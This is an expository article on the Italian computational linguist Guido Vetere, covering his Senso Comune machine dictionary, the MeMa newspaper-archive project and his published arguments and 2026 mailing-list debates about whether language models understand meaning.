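# Guido Vetere on language models, general intelligence and the power of AI companies

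## Guido Vetere's career and the Senso Comune dictionary

Guido Vetere is an Italian computational linguist who spent most of his career at IBM, founded an AI company and writes about artificial intelligence in Italian for general readers. Much of his writing concerns large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and their developers usually train them further to follow instructions. Vetere came to these systems from an older line of work, in which researchers write down the meanings of words in a form that a computer can process. That work draws on Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a linguistic sign is the union of an expression (the signifier, such as the sound or spelling of "shoe") and a concept (the signified). It also uses ontologies, which in computing are formal descriptions of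 the kinds of things that exist in a domain and how they relate. An ontology might specify, for example, that a shoe is an artifact and that no artifact is an event.

Vetere earned a degree in philosophy of language at Sapienza University in Rome under the lexicographer Tullio De Mauro, with a dissertation on computational linguistics. He then joined IBM Italia and led its Center for Advanced Studies in Rome and Trento, according to *Guido Vetere*, an undated profile by the research centre of the translation company Translated. In April 2016 he was still speaking for IBM, at a Sapienza seminar on "cognitive computing", the company's label for AI systems such as Watson. His slides, *Ricerca ed Industria nell'Ecosistema del Cognitive Computing* (2016), presented ontologies and knowledge bases alongside learning from data.

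In July 2023, La Voce di New York's *Intelligenza artificiale meraviglie e pericoli* described Vetere as the former director of IBM Italia's study centre, now a university teacher and the founder of the AI company Isagog. He is an adjunct professor of artificial intelligence at Guglielmo Marconi University, which he listed as his second affiliation on a 2023 paper. He was still representing Isagog in February 2026.

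Isagog gives Vetere a commercial interest in the questions he writes about. The company builds systems around explicit, structured knowledge, and he argues in public that language models need that kind of support. His dictionary work shows that this conviction is much older than the company.

Vetere keeps a blog, *Cervelli nella vasca* ("Brains in a vat"), on Nòva100, the blog platform of the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. In its motto, which adapts a philosophical thought experiment, your brain has left your body and sits in a flask full of words that keep it alive. Posts from December 2025 to July 2026 range from negation in language to the data company Palantir. He also argues with other Italian scholars on the Nexa list, the public mailing list of the Nexa Center at the Politecnico di Torino. In *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, posted there in May 2026, Beppe (2026)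 replied to a digest that included a message from Vetere about an open letter on AI. The Centro per la Riforma dello Stato (CRS), a political research centre in Rome, has also given him a platform. His company works with the left-wing daily il manifesto on the newspaper's archive.

### How Senso Comune works

Senso Comune ("common sense"), an open dictionary of Italian for machines, is the project that best explains Vetere's outlook. It began in November 2006, when a group of linguists, logicians and computer scientists met at a symposium of the IBM Italia Foundation in Rome. English had WordNet, a free database from Princeton that groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Vetere, Oltramari and colleagues (2011) recall in *Senso Comune, an Open Knowledge Base for Italian* that researchers could use similar databases for Italian without paying,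 but Italian industry made little use of them. The group thought this gap was holding back software for businesses and public services.

Vetere set out the reasoning behind Senso Comune in an early paper of his own, *Verso un lessico computazionale aperto per la lingua italiana*, written while the software was still a prototype. He observed that most information systems treat words as mere sequences of letters, which makes it harder for citizens to find public documents. Ordinary dictionaries are of little help because they define words with more words. Formal ontologies describe concepts precisely but attach few words to them. Senso Comune was meant to connect words with concepts, which he called signifier and signified, following Saussure.

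De Mauro chaired the non-profit association behind the project. For the project, he released the entries for the 2,071 most basic words in the GRADIT, his large dictionary of Italian usage. These words make up about 90% of Italian speech and writing. Vetere's team estimated that marking up the entries by hand for a database would take about three years of work. But they could not fully automate the conversion, because the printed entries often do not mark the difference between a usage example and a shade of meaning. So a program did a first conversion and a linguist corrected it. The web platform opened in 2009.

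The ontology came from DOLCE, a general-purpose scheme from a laboratory in Trento. It separates things that exist whole at any moment, such as cars and people, from things that unfold in time, such as concerts and wars, and then divides them further. Contributors answered plain questions without seeing the scheme, and a decision tree used their answers to choose a category.

Oltramari, Vetere and colleagues tried the procedure with several users, and in *Senso Comune* (2010) they illustrate it with the word *scarpa* (shoe). De Mauro's definition describes an item of clothing, of leather or other material, that covers and protects the foot. The user answers that you can touch or see a shoe, that you can count shoes, that you can't say a shoe "is happening", and that a shoe is a product of human activity. The last answer places the sense under ARTIFACT. Asked what shoes are for, the user types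 "to walk" and picks the right sense of that verb from a list. The database then records walking as the typical FUNCTION of shoes, which links the noun to a verb.

The link between a sense and a category is deliberately loose, and the group loosened it further over the years. In Vetere's early paper each sense had at most one concept. By 2011 that had run into words like "book". If the sense covers only artifacts, it fits "Mary burnt the book" but fails for "this book on logic is hard going", where the book is a text. Vetere and colleagues answered with a compound category whose members consist of exactly one artifact and one social object. A 2014 overview by Caselli, Chiari and colleagues, in *Senso Comune as a Knowledge Base of Italian language*, gives a weaker definition, which they call ontological commitment:

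S ↦ C ⇔ ∃s, c ( S(s) ∧ C(c) ∧ refers_to(s, c) )

A sense S commits to a concept C when some occurrence s of the sense refers to some thing c of type C. On this definition, "book" can commit to both artifacts and texts without a compound of the two. The group accepted that, as a result, a program can no longer infer facts about the world directly from relations between words. Two words may be synonyms in the dictionary without their categories being identical in the ontology. Vetere and his co-authors took this position on principle. They held that languages exist in use, that their regularities come from social consensus, and that word meanings are too vague to serve as logical predicates.

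The first large test covered 4,586 senses of 1,111 basic nouns. Twelve students classified them, and a smaller team, including Vetere, reviewed the results. After six months, 59% of the senses had a settled category, 33% had caused discussion, and 8% had exposed gaps or faults in the ontology. The amount of discussion suggests that common sense is far from a ready-made ontology, even for ordinary nouns. Abstract categories caused more trouble than people, animals and artifacts. The most troublesome was IDEA, which was also the largest category, with 689 senses. The group responded by allowing several categories per sense. Later it dropped IDEA as too vague and replaced it with a broader category for social and mental objects, with subcategories for information and organisations.

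### Users, verbs and size

Senso Comune's users could add words, senses and relations between senses, and could comment on existing content. Vetere had considered building on Wiktionary but decided against it because Wiktionary gives each word a page but has no identifiers for individual senses, so contributors can record that two words are synonyms but not in which senses. Senso Comune also controlled who could write to each part of the database. The project took Wikipedia as an inspiration, but in 2011 its community had only about 200 people, about 40 of them active.

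Verbs needed a different treatment because much of a verb's meaning lies in who does what to whom. A verb frame records these participants. The plan was to parse the dictionary's examples for 740 basic verbs by program, correct the parses by hand, and then give each participant a role and an ontological category. In *leggere un libro* (to read a book), the unstated reader has the role AGENT and the category person, while the book has the role THEME and is categorized as both idea and artifact. In *leggere un autore* (to read an author), which uses the same sense of the verb, the author has the role SOURCE and the category person. Annotators in the pilot trials reached very good agreement on the grammar but only fair agreement on roles and categories.

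Papers give different counts for the dictionary's public core. Oltramari and colleagues reported 2,075 words with about 16,000 senses in 2010. *Enriching the "Senso Comune" Platform with Automatically Acquired Data* (Caselli, Vieu and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed count, 2,071 words with 11,939 senses, of which 3,827 belong to verbs. The project also had a much larger database of about 130,000 words, which only researchers and selected contributors could use. The public core's licence ruled out commercial use, although the project had set out partly to serve Italian industry.

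### Matching the dictionary with WordNet

In 2014, the group tried to connect Senso Comune with other resources by matching its senses with those of MultiWordNet, an Italian database built on the English WordNet. For example, Senso Comune defines one sense of "day", in translation, as "amount of hours of work done in one day", while MultiWordNet has "the recurring hours established by contract or usage for work". A person can see that these are the same sense, but a program that compares wording finds little in common beyond "hours" and "work".

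Caselli, Vieu, Strapparava and Vetere combined two methods of comparing word senses. The first counts the words that two descriptions share, adjusted for length. Since only 8% of MultiWordNet's Italian entries had a definition in Italian, the researchers built descriptions from synonyms and neighbouring concepts. The second method represents each sense as a list of numbers based on its position in WordNet's network of relations, and compares the lists.

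They compared the output with 166 noun pairs and 350 verb pairs that people had matched. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, recall is the share of right matches that the program finds, and the F-measure combines the two and is low if either is low. The combined method reached a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.61 and an F-measure of 0.64 for nouns, and 0.61, 0.38 and 0.47 for verbs. The methods did better than random matching, which scored 0.14 for nouns and 0.08 for verbs, but they missed most of the verb matches, often because two dictionaries worded the same meaning differently. In a separate task, the researchers extracted simple verb frames from annotated text with 68% accuracy.

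The manual matching is more interesting for Vetere's later thinking. Of 6,730 Italian noun senses checked by hand, only 2,131, or 31.7%, had a counterpart in MultiWordNet. In the 2014 overview, Caselli and colleagues connect this with Saussure's principle that signs are arbitrary, and call for more attention to how each language builds its own conceptual view of the world. The figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because MultiWordNet may lack many Italian senses, especially rare ones. In the sample of basic senses that the group used to score its programs, coverage of nouns rose to 62%. Some of the gap surely reflects real differences between Italian and English, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

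### MeMa and the return to verbs

Vetere's more recent technical work applies the same ideas to newspaper text. MeMa, short for *Memoria Manifesta*, is an AI system for the archive of the newspaper il manifesto. The artists Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico started it with the newspaper in 2020, and its first version suggested related archive articles under each new one. Persico (2023) told the newspaper's readers in *Mema, un‘IA cyberdiversa* that Isagog had joined the project in February 2023.

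The new version turns the archive of about 650,000 articles into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that users can query. Alexander, Bartocci, Vetere and colleagues wrote their own ontology for it because existing ones could not represent acts of interpretation (*Harnessing Il Manifesto Newspaper Archive for Knowledge Base Creation*, 2023). Their ontology separates the string "Aristotle" at a given place in an article from the interpretation of that string as the philosopher's name. The system records which person or program made each interpretation, so that an editor can trace and correct mistakes.

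On a small sample of 30 randomly chosen articles, the software recognised names with an F-measure of 0.93 for people, 0.88 for places and 0.78 for organisations. The next step links each name to an entry in an outside database. In a preliminary check, about 10% of these links were wrong.

The team also tested language models on the headline *Di Maio al Colle, ma non da Mattarella*, roughly "Di Maio at the Colle, but not to see Mattarella". "Colle" means hill, and here it stands for the Italian presidency. GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 both linked "Colle" to the president's residence and identified both politicians, though Llama 2 gave the wrong dates for Di Maio's time as foreign minister. GPT-4 also suggested that Di Maio was acting without the president's instructions, which the researchers called "pretty inventive". In other tests, an open model turned "governo Meloni" into a person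 called Matteo Meloni, apparently a blend of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and her deputy, Matteo Salvini.

Alexander and colleagues still expected language models to replace much of their older software. They preferred to run open models on their own machines, accepting somewhat less capable models in exchange for control and lower cost, because il manifesto did not want to depend on outside companies. They excluded automatic article writing from the project. When Vetere and colleagues presented MeMa in Rome in February 2026, CRS's *Memoria Manifesta* (2026) described it as based on local AI, with "limited and controlled" use of the big technology companies' models.

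In 2024 Vetere returned to verb frames, this time using a language model for the annotation. In *Subcategorization of Italian Verbs with LLMs and T-PAS*, Simonetti, Jezek and Vetere (2024) further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on T-PAS, a hand-made lexicon of Italian verbs, to identify the pattern a verb follows in a given sentence. In repeated rounds of training, the model reasons towards several answers and is rewarded for reasoning that ends in the right one. They conclude that combining a curated lexicon with a neural model can improve this kind of analysis for Italian. In their view, language models have made knowledge about words implicit, but specialised fields still need a verb's arguments to be made explicit.

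## His argument that text statistics are not understanding

In *Save the linguistic sign*, Vetere argues that a program that learns only from sequences of words has no access to what people mean by them. This is the general reason behind his work on dictionaries and ontologies. The essay is undated, but 2021 is the most likely year. The *Research Report 2021* (2021) from Imminent, Translated's research centre, lists Vetere among its experts. Slator's *Translated's Research Center "Imminent"*, an article from before 20 September 2021, mentions pieces on AI and machine translation in that report. The essay also does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

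The argument has four steps:

1. A model receives only signifiers. Writing preserves the visible half of the linguistic sign, and the program turns that half into numbers.
2. Models succeed all the same, because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. This is the distributional hypothesis, which linguists such as J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris made popular in the middle of the twentieth century.
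3. People understand in another way. They use abduction, which is reasoning from clues to the hypothesis that best explains them, and they draw on the situation, the speaker's purpose and shared knowledge of the world.
4. More text and more computing power therefore produce a better surrogate for human command of language, but never its equivalent. Vetere calls the belief that they could the "quantitative illusion".

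### What the company of words reveals

Vetere illustrates the second step with a Martian linguist, who reads that someone went to school by bike, to the office by car and to the restaurant by taxi. The Martian could guess that school, office and restaurant are alike in some way, and that bike, car and taxi are too.

A program can reach the same guess by counting. Suppose it counts how often each word follows "to" or "to the", and how often it follows "by". School, office and restaurant each get (1, 0), while bike, car and taxi each get (0, 1). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such pairs of numbers, which is 1 for school and office and 0 for school and bike. The program has separated places from vehicles using only word order. It can't yet distinguish a school from a restaurant, but further sentences about teachers and waiters would allow it to.

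In *Translating without signs*, which restates the argument after ChatGPT's release, Vetere points out a logical gap in the distributional hypothesis. Synonyms can be swapped without changing the truth of a sentence, so they turn up in similar sentences. The hypothesis is the converse, that words found in similar sentences have similar meanings, and this doesn't follow. "Hot" and "cold" both describe soup, weather and baths, yet they are opposites. Vetere accepts that very large collections of text reveal "vestiges" of semantic relations, but he traces most of the notorious biases of neural language models to this kind of induction from data that nobody controls.

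Vetere's third step is that human understanding has little to do with statistics. When someone at dinner says "pass me the salt, please", the others respond without uncertainty because they know what is on the table, who is sitting there and what people do at dinner. Children learn to class cats with dogs by connecting words with things in real situations and asking their parents about words, not by hearing the two words in the same phrases. For a reader, a text is a set of clues to what its signs mean, an idea Vetere takes from Umberto Eco's *Lector in fabula* (1979). He compares a computer reading a text to a crab that walks among human footprints on a beach and cannot work out why they are there.

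These examples support Vetere's argument less strongly than he suggests. Diners may feel no uncertainty about the salt, but that doesn't show how their brains arrive at the response. Abduction and statistics are also compatible, since a doctor who looks for the most likely cause of a set of symptoms is using both. The examples do establish that people draw on things that training on text alone leaves out, such as the sight of the salt cellar.

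Vetere still considers the technology useful. In the restatement, he borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of language to an old city with very different districts, and argues that programs with no grasp of meaning can do well in many of them. His main example is machine translation. He doesn't expect a machine to translate Proust into Italian better than the novelist Natalia Ginzburg. But he says people produce millions of texts every day that she would never have wanted to translate, and that a statistical approximation is good enough for most business texts.

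His example of the limit is "cherry picking". Google translated the sentence "cherry picking is an argumentative fallacy" into Italian as a statement about harvesting cherries. Vetere concluded that the program needed semantic frames, structures that would show that fruit doesn't fit with "argumentative fallacy". He wrote that expecting ever larger networks to solve such puzzles was like planning to reach the moon with a skyscraper. But the phrase is a poor test of that claim, because English writers often use it about arguments, and the word "fallacy" in the same sentence is a clue that a distributional model can use. His argument is stronger for metaphors that nobody has invented yet, because no existing text contains them, though even there he ends with the hedge "At least, that's the hope".

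### What Judea Pearl's result rules out

Vetere cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award for work on causal models, to argue that the limit is one of principle. Pearl describes a "ladder" of causal knowledge. On the lowest rung, a person observes which things occur together. On the next, the person acts and sees what changes, and on the top rung, the person works out what would have happened otherwise. According to Vetere, Pearl formally proved that knowing correlations is not enough to reach the higher rungs.

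A small example shows what is right about this. Two quantities, X and Y, are each either 0 or 1. In model A, X is the toss of a fair coin and Y copies X. In model B, Y is the coin toss and X copies Y. Both models produce (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) half the time, so we can't tell them apart however many pairs we observe.

Now suppose that someone sets X to 1 by hand, which cuts X off from whatever normally determines it. In model A, Y copies X and becomes 1. In model B, Y is still a coin toss. Pearl writes do(X = 1) for this kind of intervention, so the comparison looks like this:

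Observation: P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 in both models

Intervention: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 in model A, and 1/2 in model B

A barometer is like X in model B. It follows the weather, and pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm.

So correlations alone can leave causes undetermined. But Vetere goes further and writes that a causal model is always a human construction that "cannot be derived from data". The example covers only observational data, and an experiment could help tell the two models apart. If someone sets X to 1 ten times, the chance under model B that Y is 1 every time is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so ten ones in a row would be strong evidence for model A.

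Text doesn't fit neatly on the lowest rung either. Its writers have acted on the world and described the results, so it is full of reports of experiments and statements about causes. A model that has learned from books on meteorology can predict the right answer to a question about pushing a barometer's needle, although it has never handled a barometer. People also get much of their causal knowledge from reading, and few readers have tested for themselves whether smoking causes cancer. Pearl's theorem still leaves room for doubt about a model's answers, since texts also contain false causal claims, and a model might repeat true ones without being able to work out a new case. The theorem doesn't settle whether a model can do this, but experiments could.

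The argument therefore fails as a proof at the step from Pearl to language. Vetere presents that step as his opinion in *Save the linguistic sign*, but in the restatement he writes that it is "easy to see".

Systems that act weaken the appeal to Pearl further. When a model changes a line of a program, runs the program and receives an error message, it has intervened and observed the result. If its developers then train it on whether such attempts succeed, its training data no longer come only from passive observation. The first premise, that a model receives only signifiers, fits such a system badly, because the error message depends on what the program did. Vetere discusses systems with tools in his 2026 writing. The part of the third premise about feelings, interests and personal history survives best from the original argument, because running a program does not supply them.

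### Prosdocimo and Figaro

In *Posso chiamarti Prosdocimo?* ("May I call you Prosdocimo?"), Vetere recounts a conversation he had with ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after its release. He opened with the question in the title, hoping for some surprise at such an odd name, and ChatGPT politely agreed. Then he asked whether it knew that Prosdocimo was a character in a Rossini opera. Prosdocimo is a poet in *Il turco in Italia* who watches the other characters in search of a plot for his comedy. ChatGPT confused him with Figaro, placing him in *The Barber of Seville* as the man who helps Count Almaviva court Rosina.

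When Vetere named the right opera, ChatGPT replied that he was mistaken. When he asked for the main characters of *Il turco in Italia*, it listed Prosdocimo, then said a few lines later that Prosdocimo was not in the opera. The plot it gave was a jumble of Rossini roles. Vetere pointed out that it was raving, and the session ended with the message "Conversation not found".

Vetere gives two explanations for the errors. The first is that writers mention Figaro far more often than Prosdocimo, so a minor character can "collapse" onto the famous one. The second is that the system imitates the style of a coherent conversation without checking its statements against each other, so it could contradict itself about whether Prosdocimo is in the opera. Both are plausible, though Vetere offers the first only as a probable account of a single conversation. Testing it would require asking about many obscure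 characters and seeing whether the wrong answers tend to confuse them with better-known ones.

The dialogue is now dated. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the first ChatGPT, and many can search the web before they answer. They still make factual errors, but we can't judge how often from a mistake about Rossini in 2022.

Vetere expected optimists to promise that bigger networks or added logical reasoning would soon repair the faults, and he replied that the underlying problem was one of knowledge rather than technique. A search engine leaves the reader to judge what it finds, while a question-answering system aims to tell the reader how things are. For comparison, Vetere cited IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 although, by his account, about one answer in four was wrong. Watson could estimate its own confidence and decline to answer.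 He argued that no algorithm that starts from text alone can tell truth from falsehood, because the worst deception "has the same statistical properties" as the deepest truth. He then gave a political warning about private control of judgement.

Vetere's claim is sound for a single sentence but too strong for a whole body of text. "Prosdocimo appears in *The Barber of Seville*" is as fluent as the truth, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false. But texts that mention Prosdocimo will usually also mention *Il turco in Italia*, so closer attention to the statistics would have produced the right answer in Vetere's own example. The statistics do fail as a guide to the truth where many writers repeat the same falsehood, or where hardly anyone has written about the subject.

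### The dispute over "bullshit"

Vetere also objected to the popular criticism that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a discussion on the Nexa list in April 2023, he argued that bullshit consists of misleading statements that someone makes in order to manipulate. It therefore requires a subject with intentions, and ChatGPT "honestly" declares that it has none. Marco Fioretti (2023) replied that what ChatGPT "declares" doesn't matter, and that only the people behind it, who do have intentions, are worth discussing. He added that ChatGPT, like a hammer, is an object and not a subject.

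Frankfurt's text supports Vetere in part. In the passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter need not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily tries to hide "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Frankfurt's definition therefore includes intent, but a narrower intent than the manipulation Vetere describes.

This strengthens Fioretti's reply somewhat. A company that sold a text predictor as a source of knowledge would be misrepresenting its enterprise, even if nobody there intended any particular false sentence. But that would be a criticism of the company's marketing, and it wouldn't make each answer a statement by the company. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, avoid the difficulty by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which requires an active attempt to deceive, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't.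 Vetere's objection applies only to the hard kind.

### Word embeddings as a definition of meaning

In May 2026 Vetere faced a very different opponent on the Nexa list, the computer scientist Giuseppe "Beppe" Attardi, who thought that neural networks had already given a workable account of meaning. In the thread *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), Attardi wrote that philosophers and linguists had debated the sense of words for millennia without producing a usable definition. In his view, neural networks had supplied one in the word embedding, a list of numbers that a network learns for a word from the contexts in which it occurs. The pairs of counts in the Martian example are a very crude version of this. With contextual embeddings, the network calculates a new list for each occurrence of a word, so "cherry" can get different numbers in an article about orchards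 and in one about bad arguments.

A week later, in Attardi, Tesio and Vetere's exchange *Re: Pappagalli stocastici* (2026), Attardi called this an operational definition of meaning, by which he meant one that people can build algorithms on. Giacomo Tesio, another member of the list, answered that by this standard you could define meaning as "an integer expressible in 8 bits" and build plenty of algorithms on that. He argued that embeddings record statistical relations between pieces of text, and that some of these relations come from grammar, some come from the writers' style, and only some correlate with meaning.

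Tesio's joke shows that a definition can be useful to programmers without being correct. It is unfair in one respect, because embeddings capture many of the similarities people see between words, while an arbitrary integer captures none. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, was more moderate in the earlier thread. He accepted that an embedding is an attempt to model the sense of words, but not that it is the sense itself.

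Vetere conceded more in his answer to Attardi than in his older essays. He wrote that recent AI does bear on the problem of meaning, and that on one reading it favours the view philosophers call expressivism. He rejected only the further conclusion that, because automata manage to speak without signs, signs don't exist. In some uses of language, such as law, people need an advance guarantee of what words mean, and an explanation afterwards isn't enough. Good performance by a neural network doesn't provide that guarantee. This argument is more modest than the one from Pearl, and better. It doesn't depend on a prediction about what networks will fail to do, so their progress can't refute it.

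Saussure is Vetere's main authority, but his ideas can also be used against Vetere's argument. Saussure taught that the value of a word depends on its differences from the other words in the language, and embeddings record such relations between words. Capone and Cimatti (2025), in *Sensi senza significato* ("Senses without meaning"), base their account of systems like ChatGPT on Saussure's structural linguistics, which they find effective for describing how the models work. Vetere gives a broader reading to Saussure's principle that everything in language is connected. He holds that the system of signs is part of the system of beliefs on which social and personal life rests, so a record of relations between words covers only part of that larger system.

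Attardi's second argument concerned what happens inside the models. In his view, studies in mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines a network's internal workings, were beginning to find that recent systems form abstract concepts and representations of reality. He named no particular study. If he is right, the first premise of *Save the linguistic sign* is much weaker, because a system that receives only signifiers might still build more than a table of which words follow which. Pearl's distinction suggests how to check. When researchers find a pattern inside the network that correlates with some fact about the world, they also need to alter it and see whether the model's answers change to match, because the correlation alone isn't enough.

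The exchange ended up at the question of intention again. Attardi had attacked the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. He took them to define meaning as a link between words and things, and objected that people understand "the present king of France is bald" although France has no king. Tesio pointed out that their formal definition is different. It treats meaning as a relation

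M ⊆ E × I

which contains pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i that the expression can evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. A speaker can intend to say something about a king who doesn't exist, so Attardi's example doesn't touch this definition.

Vetere joined in on 17 May and traced the definition to the philosopher Paul Grice. In 1957 Grice held that a speaker means something by intending to produce an effect in the hearer, intending the hearer to recognise this, and intending that recognition to be part of the reason for speaking. Vetere observed that Grice nowhere required the intentions to be biological or conscious, so "nothing excludes automata in principle". An argument that does exclude them came only in the 1980s, from John Searle.

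In his rejoinder, Tesio (2026) noted that Bender and Koller cite only a 1968 article by Grice, and repeated Fioretti's point that artefacts express the intent of those who build and control them. Neither remark answers Vetere's observation about Grice. That observation is very different from Vetere's essay of about 2021, in which he looked for a barrier that no amount of data and computing could cross. But he didn't attribute intentions to any existing model. He wrote that people can still tell a human being from an automaton, in law and in fact, and suggested limiting the discussion to the present day.

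## What he says today's systems can do and how to make them reliable

In December 2022 Vetere advised readers not to trust ChatGPT's answers too much. But when Italian academics issued an appeal in May 2026 against overrating such systems, he refused to sign it.

The appeal was an open letter to society, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("A realistic view of artificial intelligence"). Juan Carlos De Martin, co-director of the Nexa Center, announced it on the Nexa list on 7 May and named Enrico Nardelli as one of its promoters. Members of the list quoted its main claims in the thread that followed. The promoters grant that the technology has produced impressive and unexpected results. But they hold that generative systems combine patterns learned from data when they seem to reason, and produce the output that best fits the context statistically when they seem to know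 something. The systems have no direct access to the world and no verification mechanisms of their own. They reorganise information already in the data very well, but they don't build models of the world as people do.

The promoters see the danger in how people interpret the technology. A user who takes fluent language as proof of knowledge may mistake coherence for reliability. In the letter, they therefore invite computer scientists to explain precisely what these technologies are and are not, and ask scholars in other fields to help.

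Much of the letter resembles Vetere's own older argument that text statistics are not understanding, but he replied within about an hour that he "obviously" would not sign it. He wrote that current systems are no longer simple predictors of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In his view, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now differ less in their base models than in their harnesses, the software that runs a model in loops, gives it tools and manages what it sees. If so, the letter's claims about access to the world and verification need to be re-examined. He also asked how people know that the Earth isn't flat, since few have seen its shape or done the experiments. He argued that human knowledge is a social fact that passes through texts.

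In a second message, he objected to the form of the appeal. He argued that the promoters were rallying the scientific community behind a debatable opinion presented as "truth", and that a survey would have been more honest than a petition.

### How a harness works

Nardelli answered that generative text platforms are based on language models, "so what they produce comes from LLMs". He called the other components trimmings that don't change the system's basic nature, and said it was up to Vetere to prove otherwise. As a small experiment, Vetere proposed asking Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, what the weather will be like in Paris tomorrow. He said it would reply with something like a sunny day, a high of 24°C and a 20% chance of rain. He asked "What statistics do we have about the future?" and questioned whether a system could produce such a forecast by statistical prediction of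 tokens.

In a typical harness, the process starts when the software passes the question to the model together with a list of available tools. The model writes a request, for example:

forecast(place = Paris, date = 9 May)

The model can't carry out this request itself, so the harness sends it to a weather service and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes an answer or outputs another tool request. In programming, the result might be an error message. The model changes the code, the harness runs it again, and this repeats until the tests pass or the harness stops the loop.

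A model on its own draws its answer y to a question x from a probability distribution P(y | x). When it also has a tool's result r, it draws from P(y | x, r). Both are statistical predictions of text, but r can contain information that was not in the model's training text, such as today's weather forecast. Calling the whole system a "next-token predictor" can therefore be misleading, even if the term fairly describes the model.

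But Vetere's experiment doesn't establish this by itself. A model without tools could state 24°C just as confidently, because that is a plausible temperature for Paris in May. To find out where the number came from, we would have to read the harness's record of tool calls or compare many answers with the forecasts for those days. A user who does neither risks the confusion the letter describes.

Vetere then said Nardelli was reasoning as if cars were wheels because they move on wheels. Nardelli replied that he had never said the platforms *are* language models, only that their output comes from language models, and he left the debate there. He was right about what he had said, but that claim also fails in the weather example, because the sentence comes from the model and the 24 degrees come from the weather service. Nardelli had also cited a report on an OpenAI study which found that language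 models will always produce some plausible falsehoods, even with perfect data. That limit on what a model produces unaided doesn't show how often a system errs when it can look things up, although the system can still misread the result or fail to look.

### How much the model does

Silvia Crafa, another member of the list, asked Vetere whether the integration of all these components still rests on probabilistic correlations. He conceded that part of it does. Recognising what the user wants is probabilistic, and so is extracting "Paris" and "tomorrow" from the question, though he guessed that very small models do this. He said the link from the request to the right tool is fixed in advance, while combining the tools' results takes some form of hypothetical reasoning, "that is, abductive, that is, semi-rational". At the end, the language model only polishes the wording, without changing the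 facts. Vetere compared this last step to Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways.

Vetere's account gives the language model too small a role. In a typical agent, the model itself chooses the tool and its parameters by predicting the text of the request. Vetere cited a leak of half a million lines of Claude's code as evidence for his account. The leaked lines came from the harness of Claude Code, a programming assistant. They show how much ordinary software can surround a model, but they don't show that the model merely chooses the words.

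Giacomo Tesio used Vetere's description against him, arguing that if the model only words the answer and everything else is ordinary software, then the only intelligence in an agent is that of its programmers. He added that the model is just a lossy compression of the texts used to build it. Vetere replied that this was no truer than calling the *Mona Lisa* a panel with some paint on it, which states his disagreement without arguing for it. A better answer would have been that a model, unlike ordinary software, can interpret a request that no programmer foresaw, pick a tool for it and decide what to do when the result is unexpected.

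Vetere also gave no evidence for his claims that harnesses matter more than base models and that this explains Claude's lead. One could test this by running the same model in two harnesses and two models in the same harness. Even then, it would be hard to fully separate the harness's contribution from the model's, because developers train models to use tools.

### What changes in his earlier argument

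The premise that a model receives only signifiers now applies to its original training on text, not to the whole system. A weather service supplies measurements and calculations, and the harness passes them to the model. Vetere's 2022 warning that no algorithm can tell truth from falsehood based on text alone still holds. He wrote that in the Paris example, the question of truth is up to the people who run weather services, the same services Nardelli consults.

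The bigger change is in Vetere's view of abduction. In his older essays, abduction separated human understanding from statistics. In May 2026 he saw it in the software that reconciles the results of different tools. His evidence is thin, since he admitted that he didn't know which heuristics the companies use, but he no longer treats abduction as exclusively human. His attack on the "quantitative illusion" still stands, and the harness argument even supports it, because he attributes recent progress to how engineers combine components rather than to the size of networks.

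Vetere's remark about the flat Earth also weakens a contrast he used to stress, between children, who learn words in real situations, and programs, which have only text. He now stresses that adults get most of their knowledge from texts too. Nardelli objected that a description can be enough in mathematics, but that in the rest of science claims must ultimately be tested against reality. He added that someone who had read every novel but never felt love or sadness would understand nothing of the world. The first objection is compatible with Vetere's point. Most people accept the shape of the Earth on the word of others, but somebody had to measure it, and a system with instruments can similarly draw on new measurements. The second objection still applies to systems with tools.

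### Nardelli, Attardi and Quattrociocchi

Nardelli defended the letter as an invitation that nobody had to accept, and said several dozen colleagues had signed. On scientific questions, he wanted extensive, robust and reproducible experimental evidence, which in his view the enthusiasts lacked. He agreed with Stefano Quintarelli, another member of the list, that the technology helps where an approximate answer will do and a person remains in charge. His main worry was its effect on people, especially the young. He welcomed an Anthropic experiment in which people who learned a programming task with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The result is a good reason to teach people how to use such tools, but it isn't evidence about what the tools understand.

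Giuseppe Attardi also refused to sign. He objected mainly that the letter asked a whole community to spread one interpretation of an unsettled subject. He also argued that nobody knows what "understanding in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to say that a system lacks it. He thought systems should be judged by whether they can do the tasks people give them. As evidence of what they can do, he cited solutions to open problems in mathematics, results in theoretical physics, and a paper in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes with astonishment how Claude solved a problem.

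Nardelli dismissed Knuth's paper as an opinion. This is a weak reply, because other people can check the solution to a mathematical problem. Two days later Attardi added that Knuth had analysed Claude's procedure, a series of explorations, and that one counterexample was enough to refute the claim that models only reorganise information in their data. It refutes the claim only if "reorganise" excludes deriving something new from what is already known, and the letter's promoters would need to say whether it does.

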